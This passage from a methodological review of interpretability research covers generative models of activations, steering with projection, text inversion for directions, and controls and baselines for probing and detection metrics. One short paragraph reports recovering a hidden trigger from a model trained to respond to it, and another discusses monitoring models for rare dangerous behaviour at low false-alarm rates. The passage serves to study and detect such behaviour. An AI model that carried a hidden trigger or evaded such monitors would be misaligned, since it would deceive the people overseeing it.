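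Luo and colleagues use a GLP to make the edited activation more typical before the host processes it further:

1. Add the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activation.
2. Standardise the result, mix it half and half with Gaussian noise (t = 0.5), and remove the noise with the GLP in 20 steps, as in their check on unedited activations.
3. Undo the standardisation, put the activation back into the host, and let the host continue.

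At a higher starting noise level, more of the result comes from the GLP and less from the edited activation.

They tested this by steering the 1-billion-parameter Llama towards positive sentiment, using a difference of means as the concept vector. A language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 for sentiment and for fluency. GLPs trained with more compute raised both ratings, averaged over steering vectors at least as long as a typical activation. In separate experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, projection made the outputs express the concept more strongly at the same fluency, both for SAE features and for personality traits such as "evil". In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat a phrase about "the determination of the method", but with projection it wrote a normal sentence about official testing methods.

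These results show that projection improves steering. They are less conclusive about whether Llama uses a concept, because the projection itself changes the activation.

The push can also differ between activations. The gradient of Zhu and Khalili's quadratic score, 2Wh + w, depends on the activation h, so each activation gets its own direction. They used this gradient to steer Llama-2-7B towards truthful answers, and scored the results by multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. The adaptive push scored 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for a difference of means and 13.3% for a linear probe's direction. Replacing the individual directions with their average lowered the score to 13.5%, so the gain over the linear probe came from adapting the push to each activation. The adaptive push also raised the model's loss on ordinary text more, to 2.41, compared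 with 2.13 for the linear probe's direction.

### What the projection changes by itself

Hinjos and Urcelay tested projection on the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, with a vector running from the least to the most hydrophobic proteins. Their strongest push along this vector doubled the GLP's average loss on the activations, from 0.869 to 1.743. A single projection lowered it to 0.944, undoing over 90% of the increase. But they used the same GLP to project the activations and to compute the loss, which partly explains the low final loss. Computing the loss with a separately trained model of the activations would be a better test.

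They then looked at the proteins ESM-2 produced. In each of 30 rounds, they hid a random 10% of a protein's residues, pushed the activations at those positions, with or without projection, and let ESM-2 fill in new residues. As a control, they ran the same procedure with a push of zero, which produced the hydrophobic drift mentioned earlier. The table gives the changes in the hydrophobicity score.

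| Starting proteins | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophilic | +0.35 | +1.15 |
| Hydrophobic | −0.28 | +0.54 |

With no concept vector, projection raised the hydrophobicity score by about 0.81 for both groups, compared with the same procedure without projection. That increase is 1.77 standard deviations of hydrophobicity across natural proteins. The rewritten proteins contained more leucine and valine, which are both hydrophobic.

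If an experimenter pushed the activations of hydrophilic proteins towards hydrophobicity, projected them and compared the results with the original proteins, they would attribute this whole shift to the vector. The baseline needs to be a zero push followed by the same projection.

Pushing in the opposite direction is another useful control, because subtracting one result from the other cancels a constant bias. Hinjos and Urcelay pushed hydrophilic proteins up and hydrophobic ones down and took the difference. But the two groups also drift towards the middle during rewriting, so their changes differ by 0.61 even with a push of zero (right-hand column), and we have to subtract that amount too.

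With both corrections, the vector still had a clear effect. When the push was about an eighth as long as a typical activation, pushing up instead of down made a difference of 0.97 with projection and 0.11 without, though the 0.11 could have been chance. At the strongest push, the differences were 3.38 with projection and 1.40 without.

### Two ways a projected push can mislead

The larger effect with projection has two possible explanations. Projection may let ESM-2 respond normally to an edit that would otherwise disrupt its processing. It may also spread the edit to other properties that usually accompany the concept.

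As an example of this spreading, suppose two Gaussian coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. We push only the first, by 4, and project from t = 0.5 with a perfect model of the distribution. On average, the first coordinate ends up 2.2 higher than it would have without the push, and the second 1.0 higher. If the host's output depends only on the second coordinate, the output changes even though the host never uses the coordinate we pushed. The toy network from the first section stores baseball in the first coordinate, and only the second affects its output, so a projected push could make it appear to use baseball.

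Projection can also remove most of the edit. In the same kind of model, an edit along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 71% of its size on average, but an edit along an independent direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps only 10%. If the output then stays the same, the host may not use the concept, or the remaining edit may be too small to have an effect.

An experimenter can measure the activation after projection to see how much of the push remains and what else changed. The experimenter can also try small pushes without projection, which don't change the other coordinates. Pushing along random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect would come from a push of that size in any direction.

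Even with good controls, a failed intervention doesn't prove that the host lacks a concept. Hinjos and Urcelay also tried to make ESM-2 produce particular structures by fixing single SAE features at high values, using the feature that best detected each structure. The most accurate of these features detected zinc fingers with an F1 score of 0.907, but fixing it at a high value never produced one. They point out that a zinc finger depends on residues far apart in the chain, and editing each residue separately may not be able to coordinate them.

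### Writing text that fits a direction

The tests so far start with a concept and look for it in activations. One can also start with a direction and ask what kind of text activates it. The usual method is to search a large body of text for the examples that activate the direction most strongly, but even the best example may activate it only weakly.

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to take a direction as input and write a short passage that produces an activation close to that direction. The host model, Qwen3.6-27B, processes the passage, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and any token's activation. The training needs no concept labels, and anyone can check a passage by running it through the host once.

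This method uses a generative model of text, whereas a GLP models activations. Every activation the method finds therefore comes from a real input, which avoids the problem of atypical activations. The input could still be strange, but a separate language model assigned slightly higher probability to the passages written to match real activations than to the original texts.

To test whether the passages reveal a direction's meaning, De Schamphelaere and colleagues made difference-of-means vectors for 334 known concepts. A language model read eight passages for each vector and chose the concept from ten options. It was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% when it read the best matches from a search of 10 million tokens. The method also generated text that activated 89% of a sample of SAE features held out from training.

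The results were weaker for arbitrary details. When the researchers trained a model to respond to a hidden trigger, the method often recovered a trigger such as "Norway" from the relevant direction, but never a three-digit code. It also produced less varied passages than a search did, and descriptions of SAE features based on its passages were less accurate.

In *InverseScope*, Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) start from a single activation instead of a direction. They generate texts whose activations lie close to it, and what those texts have in common is likely what the activation encodes. They use the method on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

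Inversion is useful for checking a linear probe's label. If inverting a baseball probe produces passages full of Dominican surnames, the probe has probably learned a correlate of baseball. But these passages, like a meta-neuron's top passages, come only from the extreme end of the range, so they don't show which baseball passages the probe misses.

A meta-neuron usually has no single direction to feed into such a model. In principle, one could instead train a model to write passages for that unit, using the meta-neuron's value in the reward in place of the cosine similarity. The highest-scoring passages would then no longer depend on which web pages were sampled.

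## How to compare the tests fairly

On both Llama models, the best meta-neuron beats the best MLP neuron by 0.05 in average AUC. Before attributing that lead to what the GLP has learned, we have to rule out other explanations. The GLP has more units to choose from, its units have curved boundaries, it took more compute to train, and AUC may favor it more than another measure would. Each explanation needs its own comparison, and the GLP studies make only some of these comparisons.

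### How many units there are to choose from

The table lists the number of candidates of each kind. For the two protein models (ESM-2), the meta-neuron counts cover three noise levels.

| Host model | Layer output | MLP neurons | SAE features | Meta-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 196,608 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4,096 | 14,336 | 131,072 | 98,304 |
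| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 320 | 1,280 | 10,240 | 92,160 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 1,280 | 5,120 | 10,240 | 368,640 |

A unit that has nothing to do with the concept has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but its AUC varies from sample to sample. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the standard deviation is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)).

With 50 examples that contain the concept and 50 that don't, the AUC of a useless unit has a standard deviation of about 0.058 around a mean of 0.5. The largest of 512 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 196,608 lies about 4.5 above it. So the best of 512 useless units would reach an AUC of about 0.68, and the best of 196,608 about 0.76. Real units overlap in what they respond to, which makes these maximums somewhat lower.

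Luo and colleagues use a shortlist of 512, so every method gets the same number of chances on the validation data. Scoring on the test data then removes the remaining inflation in the scores, because a useless unit that reached 0.68 on the validation data by luck falls back to about 0.5 on fresh examples.

A large pool also has an advantage that remains even on fresh examples, because its best unit may really be better. Suppose that in two representations, each unit's true separation of the classes, in standard deviations, comes from the same bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. About two-thirds of the units then have true AUCs between 0.42 and 0.58. The best of 8,192 such units has a true AUC of about 0.80, and the best of 196,608 about 0.84. That difference is nearly as large as the GLP's lead over the MLP neurons of the smaller Llama. For the larger Llama, the same calculation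 gives 0.81 for the neurons and 0.83 for the meta-neurons, a difference about half as large as the actual lead. The spread of 0.3 is invented, so these figures show only that pool size could matter this much.

Luo and colleagues' reply about pool size applies to the SAE, which the GLP beats both when the GLP has more units and when it has fewer. The reply doesn't settle the comparison with MLP neurons, because there are more meta-neurons than MLP neurons for both host models.

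A direct check, which requires no new training, would be to draw 8,192 meta-neurons at random, run the whole search on them, and average the results over many draws. One could also enlarge the smaller pools, for instance by adding random directions of the layer output until each pool has as many candidates as there are meta-neurons. Neither GLP study reports a comparison with equal pools.

### Random labels as a control

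Running a search on meaningless labels is another way to measure what it can achieve without the concept. Hewitt and Liang introduced such control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If the real task is to tag parts of speech, the control task gives each distinct word one random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can then do well only by memorising which word got which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were about as accurate as MLP probes but more selective.

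Later papers raised two objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task looks little like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that was about 94% accurate on parts of speech was also 74% accurate on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe tested. Other evidence in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that representations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Activations usually encode the current word's identity, which makes the control task easier for any probe that can read it.

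A 1-D probe has almost no parameters with which to memorise labels, but choosing the best unit from a large pool can also fit arbitrary labels. To test for this, the control labels must follow a rule that applies to both the training and test data. If we shuffled the labels of individual examples, the chosen unit would have a test AUC of about 0.5 whatever the size of the pool. Instead, we could label texts by their last token. Suppose there are 20 possible last tokens, we label ten of them positive at random, and each unit ranks the 20 in its own arbitrary order. The best of 2,048 units would then have an AUC of about 0.94. Among 196,608 units, we should expect about two that separate the groups perfectly. These units would score similarly on new texts, because the same last tokens occur there.

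To compute selectivity for a 1-D probe, we would repeat the entire search, including the shortlist and the validation step, for many random labelings. We would then subtract the average AUC on the random labelings from the AUC on the real labels. If meta-neurons beat MLP neurons by 0.05 on both the real concepts and the random labelings, the lead would not be evidence that meta-neurons capture concepts better. Word identity is less of a problem in this comparison, because the GLP gets it from the same activations.

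Control tasks are still in use. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. Their control labels had the same overall distribution as the real ones, and they trained every real and control probe with three random seeds. They also used the controls for a measure other than accuracy, which was how strongly the next-token loss depends on the directions a probe has found. They subtracted the same quantity for the control probe's directions.

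A control can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by tracking position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recover the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

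Neither GLP study includes a control task. The position control would suit the transit peptides studied by Hinjos and Urcelay, where position is a possible shortcut. Shuffling the labels among residues at the same position in different proteins would show how much of a unit's AUC comes from position.

### Units that have learned nothing

Several recent studies of SAEs keep the real labels but test random networks, whose units training has barely shaped. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues came close to trained SAEs on average, but training changes more in some of these baselines than in others. In the strictest one for reading concepts, the encoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The table gives the accuracy of the best single feature for one SAE design (BatchTopK), averaged over three seeds.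 Guessing gives 0.5.

| Host model and layer | Trained SAE | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.721 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.766 | 0.713 |

The random encoders kept between 62% and 80% of the trained SAEs' margin over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to dictionary size, since with tens of thousands of features, some will line up with a concept by chance. Training did improve single-feature accuracy, and the trained SAE's lead was statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons across all their baselines. The other nine may have been too noisy to show a real difference, because each comparison used only three seeds.

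Another control is to randomise the weights of the network being tested. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic methods for describing features gave these SAEs scores about as high as those of SAEs from trained models. Tests that use concept labels separated the two better. *SAEBench* reports that SAEs from a trained Pythia model did much better on sparse probing than SAEs from a random one. But even a probe on the random model's residual stream was 84% accurate, compared with 94% for the trained model. The activations of a random network still carry information about which words are in the input, and on these tasks that was enough for most of the accuracy.

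For a GLP, the matching baseline is an untrained copy with the same blocks, width and noisy input. Its score is hard to predict, partly because it depends on how many dimensions the activations fill. Suppose a concept separates the classes by four standard deviations along one direction, so that a linear probe has an AUC of 0.998, and activations vary equally in every direction. The best of 196,608 random directions would have an AUC of about 0.61 if activations fill 2,048 dimensions, but about 0.95 if they fill 50. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the untrained copy could score anywhere in this range. Its later blocks also add nonlinear steps, which make the score harder to predict.

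If a GLP scores higher, comparing it with simpler baselines can help show why. Random directions have no curved boundary. Random gated units, which multiply two random projections as a GLP's first block does, add a curved boundary but not depth. A GLP trained on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would have the depth and training, but could learn nothing about the real activations beyond their mean and covariance. Probing scores rise with compute, which suggests that a GLP trained on real activations would beat all of these baselines, but neither study tested them.

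### Baselines that use the labels

Other baselines fit weights to the labels. They have different uses, because the conclusion that beating a baseline supports depends on how strong the baseline is.

| Baseline | What a meta-neuron's lead over it would show | Luo and colleagues | Hinjos and Urcelay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best host unit | The GLP offers a better unit than the host | tested | tested |
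| Difference of means | The simplest labelled direction is worse | not tested | not tested |
| Linear probe on the activation | The concept needs a curved boundary, or the probe had too few labels | tested | not tested |
| Nonlinear probe on the activation | Choosing a unit works better than fitting a flexible classifier to these labels | not tested | not tested |
| Several SAE features together | Those features lack information that the meta-neuron has, or the probe combined them badly | all features | up to 20 features |

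The difference of means is worth including because it takes little compute and is hard to overfit. If it matched the best meta-neuron, the GLP would have no advantage as a detector, even where labels are scarce. A nonlinear probe is also useful because it estimates how much of the concept a curved boundary could recover. We could use that estimate to judge whether a meta-neuron's curve could help detect the concept.

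### Baselines that see only the input

A probe on activations may do no better than a classifier that doesn't use the host model. Hazenoot and colleagues compared their probes on company texts with the word-count classifier and with a classifier that used vectors from a separate embedding model, a network that turns a text into a single vector. The table gives the AUCs, which for the probes are ranges over four host models.

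| Topic | Word counts | Embedding model | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.954 | 0.981 | 0.982–0.985 |
| Social | 0.943 | 0.977 | 0.972–0.976 |
| Governance | 0.894 | 0.918 | 0.909–0.913 |

The probes beat the word counts on every topic, but the embedding model did about as well as the probes. Success at this task therefore shows only that the hosts carry the information, as any good model of text would.

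Hazenoot and colleagues also asked each host directly whether a sentence was about the topic, and scored the sentence by the probability of "yes". For governance, the AUCs were between 0.83 and 0.86, clearly below those of the probes. But the probes were trained on over a thousand labelled sentences and could learn which ones the annotators counted as being about the topic, while the hosts were given only the question. The gap therefore need not mean that the hosts compute the right answer internally without outputting it.

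For a single unit, the natural baseline is the best single property of the input, such as whether the text contains a given word. Hinjos and Urcelay left out amino acid identity but kept disulfide bonds, which form between cysteines, so the rule "this residue is a cysteine" is true of every positive example. If 1% of the negative examples are also cysteines, the rule has an AUC of 0.995. The best meta-neuron in the small model scored 0.997, so nearly all of its success could come from recognising one amino acid.

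### New data and correlated concepts

A unit that tracks a correlate of the concept can pass every test so far, as long as the correlation holds in the test data. To check for this, an experimenter can choose the unit and its sign on one kind of data, then test both unchanged on another. The baseball unit was chosen using athletes' names, so the obvious next test is on labelled passages about baseball and other sports. Luo and colleagues report no AUC for such passages. They also did not run the tests on translated or altered inputs that Kantamneni and colleagues used for SAE features.

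The threshold should stay fixed too. Suppose the negatives' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a threshold gives 1% false alarms. If every score is 2 higher on the new data, the AUC doesn't change, but the false-alarm rate rises to 37%.

Hinjos and Urcelay split their evaluation data by protein, but closely related proteins can still appear on both sides of the split. A unit could then score well by recognising a family of similar sequences instead of the feature that defines the concept. Holding out whole protein families would be a stricter test.

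The false-positive test that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues applied to linear probes would also work for single units, though neither GLP study uses it. We would search the pool again for the best unit, this time with the first unit's false positives in place of the positive examples. If the new unit separates the original classes almost as well as the first, the original test can't distinguish the concept from its correlates.

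### AUC and false alarms

AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Someone who monitors a model for rare, dangerous behaviour can tolerate few false alarms, and units with similar AUCs can differ greatly in how much of that behaviour they detect at a low false-alarm rate.

Luo and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.87 for meta-neurons and 0.76 for SAE features on the larger Llama, but this ranking could reverse if the tests were compared by the share of positives they detect at a low false-alarm rate. If a meta-neuron with an AUC of 0.87 has values that follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, it detects 23% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An SAE feature that is active on 52% of positives and no negatives detects 52% of positives with no false alarms. Its AUC is still only 0.76, because the other positives tie with the negatives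 at zero. Whether the ranking would actually reverse depends on the real distributions, which can't be worked out from the averages.

By the same calculation, a linear probe with an AUC of 0.94 detects 45% of positives while falsely flagging 1% of negatives. Even this may not be enough for a rare concept. If one text in a thousand has the concept, about 96% of the texts the probe flags will not have it.

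Both GLP studies report only AUC for yes-or-no concepts. Hinjos and Urcelay acknowledge that the study releasing the SAEs they used relied mainly on a version of F1, and that they can't say whether the ranking would be the same on that measure. Reporting the detection rate at 1% false alarms would need larger test sets than AUC does, because with 1,000 negatives the threshold depends on only about ten texts.

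### Differences across concepts and across training runs

Some concepts are harder than others for every method, so a comparison should use the difference between the methods' scores on each concept. Hinjos and Urcelay do this, but Luo and colleagues do not. Scores on the 113 Llama tasks have a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 between tasks. If two methods' scores were uncorrelated across those tasks, an average lead of 0.05 would be 2.3 standard errors. If the correlation were 0.8, the same lead would be more than five, because most of the variation between tasks would cancel.

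Some concepts overlap, such as the numbered copies of one domain in the protein list, and so are not independent. This can be handled by grouping related concepts and resampling whole groups when computing the interval. If the 110 concepts amounted to 30 independent ones, the interval would be about 1.9 times as wide. A lead on 104 of 110 concepts would probably still hold with the wider interval, but a lead on 92, the small model's result against MLP neurons, is less certain to.

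When a study also compares several hosts or layers, some differences will look significant by chance. Hazenoot and colleagues allow for this with the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. They compare accuracy with McNemar's test, which counts only the sentences that only one of the two methods classifies correctly.

None of these statistics covers the randomness in training the GLP. If we trained it again from different starting weights, its best units might score higher or lower, and neither GLP study reports results from more than one seed. For the trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.026 to 0.039 in single-feature accuracy, which isn't far below the GLP's lead of 0.05 over MLP neurons. The SAE figures come from fewer concepts, so an average over 113 tasks may vary less between seeds.

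A second training run would also show whether the GLP learns the same units again. The baseball unit is neuron 769 in the first block of one GLP, but a matching unit in the retrained GLP could be anywhere. One could record the original unit's values on a few thousand new activations and look for a unit in the retrained GLP whose values rise and fall with them. A close match would suggest that the unit reflects the activations. If there were no match, but another unit in the retrained GLP did equally well on the baseball task, the two GLPs would represent baseball differently.

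### Labels and compute

The number of labels can determine which test performs better. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates that vary equally and independently, and examples with and without the concept differ on average by three standard deviations along the best direction. The table shows the average performance of a difference-of-means probe fitted to different numbers of labels, half of them positive.

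| Labelled examples | AUC of the difference of means |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 |

A meta-neuron with a true AUC of 0.87 would beat this direction with 100 labels, match it with about 700, and lose to it with 1,000. The 100 labels would also usually be enough to find the meta-neuron, because the best useless unit would reach an AUC of only about 0.76 on them. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, which favours the probe, so the two would be level with fewer labels.

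A comparison at one sample size is therefore weak evidence about other sizes. Hazenoot and colleagues refit their probes on subsets of the training sentences to see how accuracy depends on the number of labels. Doing the same for a meta-neuron and a linear probe would show whether a GLP helps when labels are few, which is where it has the best chance of being the better detector. Neither GLP study reports this comparison.

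Differences in compute can also make a comparison unfair. Luo and colleagues compared their GLPs with SAEs that other people had already trained. The SAEs have 0.1 billion parameters for the smaller Llama and 1.0 billion for the larger one, while each GLP has more than 3 billion. Since GLP scores rise with compute, part of their lead over SAEs may come from using more of it. A fair comparison would require training both on the same activations with the same compute, or plotting the scores of both against compute. The comparison with MLP neurons is uneven in a different way, because the neurons are already part of the host model and need no extra training.

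Tuning is part of the budget too. Luo and colleagues tune the noise level, but they don't specify which data they used to select t = 0.1. Choosing it on the test tasks would favour the GLP slightly. Pooling three noise levels, as Hinjos and Urcelay do, avoids the problem but makes the pool three times as large.

### Which comparison supports which claim

A study can meet all the requirements for one claim and leave another untested. The table separates concentration in the host from concentration in the GLP because a good meta-neuron is evidence only of concentration in the GLP.

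| Claim | Comparison that supports it | What the GLP studies provide |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable from the host's activations. | A probe on the whole activation beats the same kind of probe on an untrained host and on control labels, and keeps its lead on new kinds of data. A lead over text-only classifiers shows that the host adds something to the words. | Luo and colleagues fit linear probes on whole activations, without these baselines. Hinjos and Urcelay fit none. |
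| One of the host's own units concentrates it. | The best host unit beats the best of equally many random directions and comes close to a linear probe. | Both studies report the best host unit. Neither tests random directions. |
| The GLP concentrates it better than the host does. | The best meta-neuron beats the best host unit with equal pools, concept by concept, and in several training runs. | Both studies find a lead, with unequal pools and no repeated runs. Only the protein study compares concept by concept. |
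| Training the GLP produced that concentration. | The best unit of a trained GLP beats the best unit of an untrained one with the same architecture. | Luo and colleagues show that scores rise with training. Neither study tests an untrained GLP. |
| The host uses the concept. | Changing the concept in the host's activations changes its output more than control edits of the same size do. | Both studies steer hosts with concept vectors or SAE features. Neither intervenes on a meta-neuron. |
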